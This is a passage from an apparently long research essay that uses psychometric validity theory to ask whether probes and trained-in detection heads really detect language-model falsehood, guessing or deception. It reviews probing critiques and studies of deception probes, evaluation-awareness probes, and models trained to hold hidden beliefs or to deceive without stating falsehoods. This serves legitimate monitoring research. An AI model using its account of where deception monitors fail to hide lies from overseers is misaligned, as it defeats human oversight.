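| Frozen probe: falsehood | *0.50* | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Frozen probe: uncertainty | 0.25 | *0.49* | 0.18 |
| Frozen probe: topic | 0.59 | 0.17 | *0.68* |
| Self-report: falsehood | *0.32* | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Self-report: uncertainty | 0.18 | *0.35* | 0.13 |
| Self-report: topic | 0.51 | 0.15 | *0.60* |
| Head: falsehood | – | 0.37 | 0.71 |
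| Head: uncertainty | 0.37 | – | 0.30 |

The falsehood head seems to measure mostly how obscure the subject is, which counts against it as a detector. It correlates more with the topic probe (0.59) than with the falsehood probe (0.50), even though the topic probe shares neither its trait nor its method. It also correlates at 0.71 with the topic head. Convergent evidence alone doesn't distinguish the falsehood head from the uncertainty head, because they have similar correlations with their matching probes (0.50 and 0.49) and self-reports (0.32 and 0.35), but the rest of the table does.

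Of the measures of falsehood, only the head correlates closely with topic. The topic head correlates at 0.20 with the falsehood probe and 0.13 with the falsehood self-report, and both correlations should be higher if models really do say more false things about obscure subjects. Campbell and Fiske require traits to relate to one another in the same way whatever the method, and the falsehood head fails this test. The uncertainty head does much better. Its one failure is that it correlates slightly less with the self-report of uncertainty (0.35) than with the falsehood head (0.37), which suggests that the heads share some variation because they use the same method. Campbell and Fiske thought this kind of failure was typical of psychological tests.

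Cronbach and Meehl square such correlations to get rough bounds. If falsehood were by definition unrelated to topic, at least 0.59², or about 35%, of the variation in the falsehood head's scores would be irrelevant, so at most 65% would be relevant. The correlation of 0.50 with the falsehood probe gives a tentative lower bound of 25% for the relevant part. Obscurity probably does cause some falsehoods, so the upper bound is too low.

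The method has two weaknesses when applied to detectors. First, the frozen probe and the head are not very independent. They start from the same base model and often learn from the same labels, so a labeller's systematic mistakes would raise the 0.50. Campbell and Fiske accept partly dependent methods if one compares the correlations with one another instead of taking each at face value. Training the probe and the head on labels from different sources would also help. Second, when two measures of a trait disagree, the correlation doesn't show which is wrong, and a head may disagree with a frozen probe because the head is better.

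### Whether the property causes the score

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Correlations can be evidence of validity, but they aren't part of its definition.

This definition rules out a detector that reads a mere correlate. Compare two ways in which obscurity, guessing and a detector's score could be connected:

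$$\text{obscurity} \rightarrow \text{guessing} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

$$\text{guessing} \leftarrow \text{obscurity} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

A detector's score might depend on whether the model is guessing or on how obscure the subject is. If the model guesses about nearly all obscure subjects and few others, the AUC will be nearly the same in both cases, but the detector is a valid measure of guessing only in the first. If the score depends on obscurity, making the model recall a fact about an obscure subject would not change it.

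The definition is harder to apply when training created the attribute. In the earlier example of the forty families whose birth years a reference book gets wrong, detector training adds a direction that marks those families, and movement along it changes the score. Both conditions hold, so the detector is a valid measure of something its own training created. By the same reasoning, any trained-in detector would be a valid measure of whatever direction it reads. The definition is useful only if someone has specified the attribute without reference to the score. If that attribute is guessing, the detector fails for the forty families, because the alarm doesn't depend on whether the model recalls their birth years.

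Training can also create an attribute that the model itself uses. Suppose the adapter adds a direction meaning roughly "this looks invented", and later layers use it, so the adapted model starts to hedge its claims. The detector is then a valid measure of that attribute in the adapted model, because the attribute exists there and causes the score. The base model has no such attribute, so the same reading fails Borsboom and colleagues' first condition when taken as a claim about the base model. A validity claim about a trained-in detector therefore has to name the model as well as the property.

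The causal definition requires a causal connection, but not a strong one. A head would satisfy it even if guessing caused only 5% of the variation in its output and topic caused the rest, so the definition can't replace the discriminant comparisons in the table. Its first condition is also controversial. Zhao (2023), in *Measuring the non-existent*, argues that theories of measurement run into trouble by starting with the assumption that a measurable thing exists, and proposes putting validity first. This objection has some force for detectors, since it is an open question whether a model has any single state that deserves to be called lying.

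### Asking a model how it feels

A measurement is reactive if it alters what it measures. For example, people who report an emotion may come to feel it differently. Training a detector into a model can alter the states it is meant to detect, whereas fitting a probe to a frozen model can't. Asking the model a question can also alter those states, because the question becomes part of the text the model processes.

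Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured the effect of asking a model about its state. Eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each held 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. The study covered four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They built the wellbeing probe by taking the difference between a model's average activations when told to act happy and when told to act sad, and built the other probes similarly. After each turn, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it couldn't affect later turns.

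The ratings were only weakly related to the probe's reading during the reply just before the question. When that reading was one standard deviation higher, the rating was 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. When the reading at the first token of the model's answer was one standard deviation higher, the rating was 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations higher. Over the ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus went up while the probe readings for the same states went down.

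Martorell and Bianchi found that asking for a rating shifted the probe's reading at the start of the answer by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same position after an ordinary user message. Asking about the length of the previous reply produced the same median shift, so the shift doesn't come from asking about feelings in particular.

It is less clear whether the state itself changed. The probes came from averages over whole replies, so they may measure something else at a token where the model is about to print a digit. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that the reading there may partly reflect the rating itself. The neutral question had an equally large effect, which could be explained at least as well by the probe no longer measuring the state as by a change in the state. Either way, the rating is a poor guide to the state the probe detected before the question was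 asked.

Validity theorists would disagree about these ratings. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activations along a probe's direction, the matching rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, which is the kind of causal link Borsboom and colleagues ask for. The discriminant evidence is much worse, since a rating followed its own probe more closely than the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. The four ratings also correlated with one another at 0.23 on average, although the probe readings before the question correlated at −0.10. This looks like what Campbell and Fiske found in questionnaires, where answers agree because they share a format. A model's rating of itself was also associated with its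 rating of the user (0.27 to 0.38) almost as closely as with its rating of "the assistant" in the third person (0.31 to 0.44).

None of these models was specially trained to report its states. Such training might make ratings more specific, but it would also make reactivity harder to check. Martorell and Bianchi could compare the same conversation with and without the question. An adapter that is always on alters every activation the detector reads, so the only way to compare without it is to run the base model on the same text. IntroLM and *Split Personality Training* avoid part of this problem because their adapters leave the answer unchanged.

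### A phase transition in the instrument

A precise, repeatable measurement can still mostly reflect the instrument. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes four months spent on such a result. The instrument was a ring of tokens in which a language model repeatedly replaced each token with one it chose from the neighboring tokens, so its output became its input. The temperature setting controlled how random the choices were. Below a critical temperature, which Vera Zúñiga located between 0.4343 and 0.4391, the ring froze, and the measurements matched a class of phase transition known from physics.

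The frozen state was a ring of mostly line breaks. At the lowest temperature, 81 of the 96 positions held the same newline token. When a position's neighbors are newlines, the model's most likely output is another newline, so the pattern sustains itself. Adding a single start-of-text token before each group of neighbors cut the most common token's share of the ring from 74.4% to 24.1%. Models trained for this kind of replacement, by filling in blanks, showed no transition.

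Vera Zúñiga sorts readings of this kind by varying the model while holding the instrument fixed, then varying the instrument while holding the model fixed. One reading from the same ring, the rate at which a single changed token spreads to other positions, qualified as a fact about a model. It rose from −0.0185 at step 256 of one model's training to 0.1923 at step 1,000, and only the model changed between those steps.

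Vera Zúñiga attributes the phase transition to the probe alone, which is slightly too strong. GPT-2 Medium never froze in the same ring, and its most common token filled only 14.7% of the positions. The transition therefore depends on both the ring and the model. But it still doesn't show how models normally behave, since a model writing ordinary text never goes back to replace a token.

The training recipe for a trained-in detector includes the labels, the size of the adapter and the layer that the head reads. A researcher could apply one recipe to two models, only one of which had learned the facts in question. If the detector did equally well in both, its accuracy wouldn't depend on whether the model had learned those facts. She could also keep the model and change the recipe, even using arbitrary labels, as a control task does. A frozen probe leaves the model unchanged, but a trained-in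 detector produces a different adapted model with each recipe. Only the starting model can stay fixed, so some of what looks like an effect of the recipe will be a real change in the model.

### Whether accuracy is enough

People who use detectors have a reasonable argument for ignoring all of this:

1. People use a detector to decide whether to trust, check or block an answer.
2. For that decision, the score matters only because it predicts whether the answer is wrong.
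3. Testing the detector on labelled answers it has never seen measures how well it predicts this.
4. So anyone who knows the test accuracy doesn't need to know what the score measures.

Cronbach and Meehl accept judging a test by its predictions when it is used for practical selection. An employer who tests applicants by having them arrange blocks doesn't care about blocks, as long as the test predicts who will do well at the job. Lin's standards for a text classifier are similar. Many psychological constructs have proved vaguer than the predictions they were supposed to explain, so it can be sensible to rely on the predictions alone.

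The second premise is too narrow, since the best response to a wrong answer depends on why the model gave it. If the model guessed, letting it search the web may fix the problem. If it knew the right answer and gave a false one, a search tool won't help, and its developer has a more serious problem than a missing fact. A detector that doesn't distinguish these cases can still be useful for blocking answers, but it helps little in deciding what to do next.

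The third premise is true only of answers that resemble the labelled ones. Suppose a detector flags every citation to an obscure journal and responds to nothing else. If 80% of those citations are invented in the labelled data, 80% of its alarms are correct. Now the developer gives the model a search tool, and only 10% of its citations to obscure journals are invented. The detector still flags them all, so 90% of its alarms are false. A detector that responded to guessing would have raised fewer alarms, because the model would have guessed less often. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about counselors, who have to predict how people will behave in situations where nobody has tried the test. To do this, counselors must rely on a construct, such as anxiety, whose connections to other behavior they know something about.

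Neither high accuracy nor knowing what a detector measures guarantees that it will catch false claims. A detector that perfectly detects when the model is guessing will miss a false claim that the model learned in training and recalls easily, while one that responds to obscurity will keep working as long as obscurity and error are correlated. Users can't determine from the accuracy figure which of these situations applies, but evidence about what the score measures at least suggests where to expect failures.

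How much this matters depends on whether the user can get labels for the cases the detector will run on. A company that monitors citations can check a random sample each week, find the detector's errors and retrain it. The argument from accuracy mostly works there, provided that the checks are sound. It works much less well for a detector of lies about a model's own aims. A developer can build labelled examples by instructing or training a model to deceive, but can't take a random sample of the model's ordinary statements about its aims and look up which were lies. The accuracy figure then describes the staged lies, and applying it to spontaneous ones requires a reason to think that the detector responds to something both kinds have in common.

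## Criticisms of probing and why they weigh more when the model can change

Researchers used probes to study what language models represent about grammar before anyone built lie detectors from them. Between 2019 and 2023, several papers showed that a grammar probe can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with what the model knows. Most of these papers assumed that the model stays fixed while the probe learns, which limits what can go wrong because the probe can only combine features the model already computes. When training can change the model too, most of the problems get worse, and one common remedy stops working.

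### Memorized labels

A probe that labels words by part of speech may be reading grammar from the activations, or it may just recognize each word and recall its label from training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to estimate how much memorization could contribute. Its control task gives every word a random part of speech and keeps it fixed, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

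They fitted probes to ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe identified the correct part of speech, out of 45, for 97.2% of words and got 71.2% of the control labels right, for a selectivity (the difference) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was slightly more accurate, but it could have got most of its score from memory. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by 0.1 points. Low selectivity means that the accuracy figure can't rule out memorization of the real labels, but it doesn't prove that the probe memorized them.

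In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a control task on something closer to a trained-in detector. They placed up to 200 trainable vectors, called a prefix, before the text and had GPT-2 itself name the part of speech. The prefix doesn't change GPT-2's weights, but it changes the activations at every later token, and Li and colleagues note that it can be seen as a kind of adapter. They also repeated the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The table gives percentages, with selectivity in points.

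| | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity | Real labels, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Trained prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |

The prefix had the highest accuracy on the real labels and the lowest selectivity. On the random copy, however, its accuracy on the real labels was barely above the 12.58% achieved by always naming the most common part of speech, and its accuracy on the control labels fell to 7.66%. Li and colleagues conclude that the prefix learns little by itself and that the control task gives a misleading picture of it.

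Their results also fit a less reassuring explanation. A prefix redirects computation that the model can already do, and a random model has no useful computation to redirect. In the trained model, the same computation can serve arbitrary labels, as the 74.48% result shows. A trained-in detector's failure on a random model therefore shows that the detector needs a trained model, but not that the trained model already contained the answer.

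### A selectivity calculation with an adapter

In a hypothetical example, a model writes short biographies of 40,000 people, and a detector predicts whether the model made up each birth year. For the control task, a researcher flips a coin once per person and uses the result to label all of that person's birth years. In the test set, 80% of the birth years belong to people who appeared in other sentences during training, and 20% belong to new people. The detector can memorize the labels for people in the training set but can only guess for new people, so the best possible control accuracy is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%.

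If the activation has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters, too few to store 40,000 coin flips. Say it gets 60% of the familiar people right. Its control accuracy is then

$$0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 58\%$$

Now the researcher adds a rank-16 adapter to 120 of the model's weight matrices, each 4,096 × 4,096. This gives her almost 16 million more parameters. The early layers carry the person's name, so the adapter can respond to a name there and push the activation along the probe's direction *w* if that person's coin said "invented", or the other way if it said "correct". The gradient described earlier, (*p* − *y*)*w*, rewards this push wherever the label *y* came from. If the adapter learns 95% of the familiar people, control accuracy is

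$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 86\%$$

| | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Same probe with adapter | 84% | 86% | −2 points |

The adapter raises accuracy by 4 points on the real labels and by 28 points on the coin flips. Selectivity can fall below zero because each person's coin-flip label is fixed, while the real label can change between answers, since the model may recall the person's birth year in one and invent it in another. Hewitt and Liang measured a selectivity of −0.7 for one of their probes of sentence structure.

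To find out whether memorization explains the 4-point gain, the researcher can score familiar people, whose labels the detector saw in training, separately from new people. Suppose the frozen probe gets 80% on both groups. If the adapted detector gets 84% on both, memorizing individuals can't explain the gain. But if four-fifths of the test cases come from familiar people, the detector could also reach 84% overall by getting 85% on them and 80% on new people, and the whole gain would then come from familiar people.

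A gain on new people could still come from a general rule in the labels, such as that models usually invent birth years for minor nobility. Labels set by coin flips follow no general rule, so this control task can't show how easily the adapter would learn one.

### The cost of learning a rule

Accuracy at the end of training hides how much a probe had to learn to get there. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this cost in bits. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as short a message as possible. She sends a first block of labels without compressing it. Both then fit the same probe to that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They refit the probe on everything sent so far and continue. With *K* possible labels, *t*₁ examples in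 the first block and *S* − 1 blocks in total, the length of the message is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-2} \log_2 p_{i}\big(\text{labels of block } i+1 \mid \text{activations of block } i+1\big)$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probe fitted to the first *i* blocks. If a few examples are enough to reveal a rule, the later blocks cost very little.

On ELMo's bottom layer, which represents words without their context, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random control labels. Judged by accuracy, the random labels seem better represented. But the real labels took fewer kilobits to send, 173 compared with 302 for the control labels. One layer up, the real labels took 96 kilobits and the control labels 515, compared with more than 5,000 for the uncompressed labels. A different code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself, gave 85 and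 470 for that layer.

Description length is a better measure than accuracy when an adapter can memorize. In the example with 40,000 people, each person's first label takes at least one bit on average to encode, however many parameters the detector has. Encoding the coin flips therefore takes at least 40,000 bits on average, even if the adapter eventually learns nearly all of them.

For this to work, Alice and Bob must start from the base model and train a new adapter after each block. If they trained the adapter on all the labels first and then measured the description length of a probe on the adapted activations, Bob's activations would already contain much of what Alice was supposed to send, and the message would look far too short. HARISSA's last step, a logistic regression on a model already fine-tuned to predict correctness, would give a misleadingly short message for this reason.

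A short message shows that a rule is easy to learn, but the rule may be about which journals are obscure rather than what the model remembers. Excess description length is a similar measure for fine-tuning in general.

### Activations that hold exactly what the text holds

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned the task. Their argument, for a label *T*, a sentence *S* and the model's representation *R* of it, runs as follows:

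1. The natural measure of what *R* encodes about *T* is their mutual information, *I*(*T*; *R*).
2. The model computes *R* from *S*, and processing can't add information, so *I*(*T*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*).
3. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one could recover *S* from *R*. Hence *I*(*T*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *R*).
4. The two quantities are therefore equal, whatever the model has learned.

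A perfect probe would thus reveal facts about language and nothing about the model. Any real probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex. They also object to control tasks, because a lookup table that learns nothing gets the best possible score on a control task. They add that memorizing words is part of knowing a language, so they see no reason to penalize a probe for it.

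This objection has less force for detectors. Knowing a word's part of speech is partly a matter of memorizing it, but an adapter that memorizes which birth years someone labeled as invented learns nothing about whether the model was guessing.

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT, a language model, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. BERT's activations gave higher estimates of information about parts of speech in only 5 of 11 languages, and at most 12% more information about grammatical relations. Some of the estimated gains were negative, although the true gain can't be negative. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning from limited data and suggest that probing should study how easily a learner can extract the information.

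The argument applies equally to an adapted model. As long as each text still produces different activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does, and so do the base model's. An adapter that raises AUC from 0.867 to 0.905 therefore makes the label easier to extract but adds no information about it. In a frozen model, ease of extraction results from earlier training. Detector training optimizes it directly, so easy extraction afterwards is largely evidence that the detector training worked.

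Injected steering vectors are an exception, because the text holds no trace of them.

### Features that the model does not use

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe reads. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by deleting the information. They fit a linear probe for a property, removed the probe's directions from the activations, and fit another probe to what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe beat guessing the most common label, then checked whether the model could still predict words.

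In BERT's last layer, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing. Deleting this information changed the accuracy of BERT's word predictions from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting information about broad parts of speech lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting the property hurt BERT's predictions. Deleting phrase-boundary information had slightly more effect when BERT had to predict a hidden word, lowering accuracy by about one percentage point.

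Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, examined why models encode information they don't use. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe on one of these models still identified tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on mixed tenses. Most of this tense information came from pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell to about 63% when the models started from random ones. The paper also used an artificial task where only the first letter of each string mattered. When a "c" was inserted at random into half the strings, a probe could detect it well above chance.

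In these studies, features that a probe can decode but the model doesn't use are a by-product of training for something else. Training a detector into the model is likely to produce such features, because the loss rewards features that the detection head can read and the penalty *R* discourages changes to the model's output. Adapter training can also leave traces in the activations that are unrelated to the detector's purpose.

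Amnesic probing can mislead when the detector is trained into the model. In the earlier example of a sharpened signal, an adapter copies the model's memory strength, *r*, from layer 20 to the detection head. Deleting the copy might not change the birth year the model writes, even if *r* at layer 20 determines whether the model writes the right one. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the detector reads something irrelevant to the answer. Elazar and colleagues rejected another method of removing information because it retrains the model, and they wanted to study the original model's behavior.

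### Correlated features

It seems safe to assume that a probe will ignore a mere correlate if the right feature is enough for perfect accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this is wrong. A small example shows why. Let the first number in an activation measure guessing and the second measure how obscure the subject is. The training data consist of two invented years and two correct ones:

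- invented: (1, 1) and (3, −1)
- correct: (−1, −1) and (−3, 1)

A probe along the guessing axis alone classifies all four points correctly, and the nearest points are 1 unit from the boundary. A probe along the diagonal *w* = (1, 1)/√2 also classifies all four correctly, but every point is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 units from the boundary. Logistic regression on separable data, trained long enough without a penalty on the weights, converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Here that is the diagonal probe's boundary, so the regression gives obscurity the same weight as guessing, although this doesn't improve accuracy.

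This also undermines amnesic probing, because deleting a direction that mixes two correlated features removes some of both. Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that did not use a given concept and then tried to delete that concept from them. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of words such as "never". Whenever these words were correlated with contradiction in the data used for deletion, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. Amnesic probing would have wrongly indicated that the classifier relied on them.

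With a frozen model, a diagonal probe raises some false alarms about obscure subjects. If the model can change, the gradient along *w* rewards the adapter equally for strengthening the guessing signal and the obscurity signal. Obscurity is often easier to compute from the text, so its signal may well grow faster. Kumar and colleagues trained models with a probe's gradient for the opposite purpose, to hide a concept from the probe. The training did not fully remove the concept, and in one test it made a classifier that had ignored the concept start to use it.

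### Negation and banana sheds

The truth probes that failed on negated sentences illustrate how a probe can detect something correlated with truth instead of truth itself. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that more training data helped little. They added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data of probes on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. Accuracy on negated facts at the last layer rose from 40.8%, which is worse than guessing, to only 52.6%. The best of three layers reached 60.1%.

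*Truth is Universal* answers this criticism with a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. The failure may therefore have come from the choice of probe, and the model may represent truth after all.

An adapter might handle negation more easily than a probe, but its success would be weaker evidence about the base model. Given enough negated examples, the adapter could learn from the labels to reverse its answer after "not", whether or not the base model represents the truth of the whole sentence. Good performance on negation tells us about the base model only if the detector's training data contained no negated sentences.

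Another approach is to avoid labels altogether. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that behaves like a probability of truth. The method turns each question into a pair of statements, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". A probe assigns them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training minimizes

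$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second discourages answering 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions also satisfies these conditions, even a coin flip for each one. If *p*⁺ is 1 and *p*⁻ is 0 when the coin lands heads, and the reverse when it lands tails, both terms of the loss are zero for every question, which is the lowest the loss can be.

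Farquhar and colleagues also showed that this happens in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, movie reviews to classify as positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, while many of them identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They expect future unsupervised methods to have similar trouble telling a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

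The proof shows that a perfect probe exists for every property, but a linear probe on frozen activations can't express most of these probes and tends to find whatever is already prominent. An adapter removes much of this restriction because it can make a property prominent. For example, it could reach a very low loss by writing the length of the question into the activations. Avoiding labels therefore doesn't ensure that the detector reflects the model's prior knowledge, and letting the model change makes this less likely.

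### Prompts that become part of the detector

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that the wording of prompts can determine what a frozen probe measures. The paper examined probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that someone is testing it. The usual method subtracts a model's average activation on prompts that describe ordinary use from its average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and put the same tasks inside all 36 combinations.

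Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9995). Directions built from different wordings had an average similarity of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. On four Qwen2.5 models, one choice of wording made the probe's score rise with model size (a correlation of 0.94) and another made it fall (−0.82). Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. The choice of wording was enough to reproduce two contradictory published findings, though four models is a small sample.

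The performance of deception probes also depends heavily on the instructions used to create their training data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC for Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. On Gemma, the layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%. With the usual instructions, the probe's AUC was 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure. Instructions about that kind of dishonesty raised it to 0.697, although the team chose them after seeing the test results. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that there are several kinds of deception, which need different probes.

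Training can also give a probe the wrong direction when a better one is available. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on deceptive role-play and tested it on three other sets of deceptive answers. Its AUC was between 0.606 and 0.874. Probes trained on those other sets reached 0.869 to 0.950 using only 100 directions from the role-play data, so those directions contained the information needed for better detection.

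If a frozen probe depends on the wording of its training prompts, a researcher can fit another to the same model in minutes and average the two. When the detector is trained into the model, the wording also shapes the adapter, which changes the model's activations. Repeating Noël's comparison would require 36 adapters, each producing a different model, and a difference between two readings could come from the probe's direction, the activations or both. If Yoo and Skapars's experiment used a trained-in detector, the role-play data would affect which features the model computes as well as which ones the probe picks.

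Staged lies may also differ from the lies people want to catch. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which the models' written reasoning confirmed. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. A judge that read the reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the study had selected beliefs that appeared in the reasoning. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) also reports that some models can reliably deceive without saying anything false, which a probe for false statements isn't designed to detect.

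### Which remedies survive

Keeping the probe linear no longer prevents a detector from learning the task itself when an adapter is trained with the probe. On a frozen model, a linear probe adds almost no computation to what the model has done. An adapter can add computation in the layers below the probe. As in the earlier example with *u* and *v*, it can do the nonlinear step there, and the linear probe can then read the result. Making the adapter low-rank doesn't solve this, because its changes still pass through all the model's later nonlinear layers.

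Control labels still work if the researcher trains a new adapter on them the same way as on the real labels. Training only a new head would test the head but not the adapter. The choice of control labels also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Early states worked more often, so a probe could do well by reading only a state's position. To control for this, the study shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. On average, probes trained on the real labels had an AUC 0.28 higher than probes trained on the shuffled labels in a Llama model, and 0.26 higher in a Qwen model.

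For birth years, a researcher could shuffle the labels among people who are equally obscure. An adapter trained on the shuffled labels can learn how often the model invents years for obscure people, but nothing useful about which years it invents. The difference in AUC between the real detector and this one, measured on people who were not in training, estimates how much of the real detector's performance comes from something other than obscurity.

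Testing on held-out domains also remains useful when the model can change, because an adapter can't memorize labels from a subject it never trained on. The test should change the wording of the prompts and the source of the labels as well as the subject. If the same language model labels both domains, a detector that has learned to predict that model's labels will do well on both.

Causal tests also remain usable, but the researcher has to intervene on the state that the detector is supposed to measure, not on the detector's own direction. Even in a frozen model, deleting a single direction is a poor test because a new probe may find the same information elsewhere. The title of *Refit the Probe* (2026) refers to this problem. If the adapter acts only above layer 20, the activation at layer 20 is the same as in the base model. A researcher can raise *r* there for a person whose birth year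 the model doesn't know, leave the text unchanged and see whether the alarm goes off less often. The probe she uses to find the direction for *r* may also have picked up how obscure the person is, so she should check that the intervention doesn't change the model's representation of obscurity.

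## Detection heads trained together with the model

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a detection head into Anthropic's models years before most of today's detectors were built. The head, described in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, reads a question and predicts whether the model can answer it. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, used the share of correct answers as the label, and fine-tuned the whole model along with the head. The label therefore measures the model's ability to answer a question, not the truth of a statement. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it reached only 0.624 on school mathematics problems and 0.606 at predicting whether the model could guess the last word of a passage. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, the head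 estimated an 18% chance of a correct answer. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article, although the head had never been trained on questions with articles. The head was therefore not measuring obscurity alone.

### Labels from a web search

Obeso and colleagues needed labels for individual names and dates inside long answers. They collected about 24,000 prompts on subjects such as medicine, court cases and famous people, and asked models to answer with as many specific details as possible. Claude Sonnet 4, using web search, then picked out names, dates, numbers and citations and marked each as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The team counted the last two categories as invented.

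The annotator was told to be skeptical of obscure or very specific claims, and to mark them as unverifiable if it couldn't confirm them. An accurate citation to an obscure journal could therefore easily be labelled "invented".

A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. The team also rephrased Wikipedia passages, planted 904 errors in them and ran the annotator on the result. It caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) but flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items.

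That false-alarm rate limits the AUC of a detector that responds only to the truth. Suppose the rate also holds for the models' own answers, and that 300 of every 1,000 items the annotator picks out are really invented. It marks those 300 as invented along with about 111 of the 700 correct ones. A detector with perfect knowledge of the truth would rank the 300 above everything labelled "supported", but it could only tie on the 111. Its AUC would be

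$$\frac{300 + 0.5 \times 111}{411} \approx 0.865$$

The frozen probe scores about the same on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at 0.867. A detector that knew the truth perfectly would match the adapted version's 0.905 only if about 40% of the items were really invented. If the share is lower, the adapted detector must be predicting some of the annotator's mistakes.

Nobody knows the true share, and the 15.8% figure comes from rephrased Wikipedia passages, so it may not hold for real answers. There is also some evidence that the detector did not learn its annotator's habits. When the larger Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers, the 70B detector agreed slightly better with the new labels than with the old ones (an AUC of 0.941, against 0.933). If the detector had learned mistakes peculiar to Sonnet, it should have agreed better with Sonnet's labels. But the two annotators come from the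 same developer and may both be biased against obscure sources.

### Scoring tokens and scoring spans

A labelled item usually covers several tokens, and only some of them are wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may lie entirely in the last two digits. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

$$(1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\ell(y_i, p_i)\;+\;\omega\sum_{s}\ell\big(y_s,\ \max_{i\in s} p_i\big)$$

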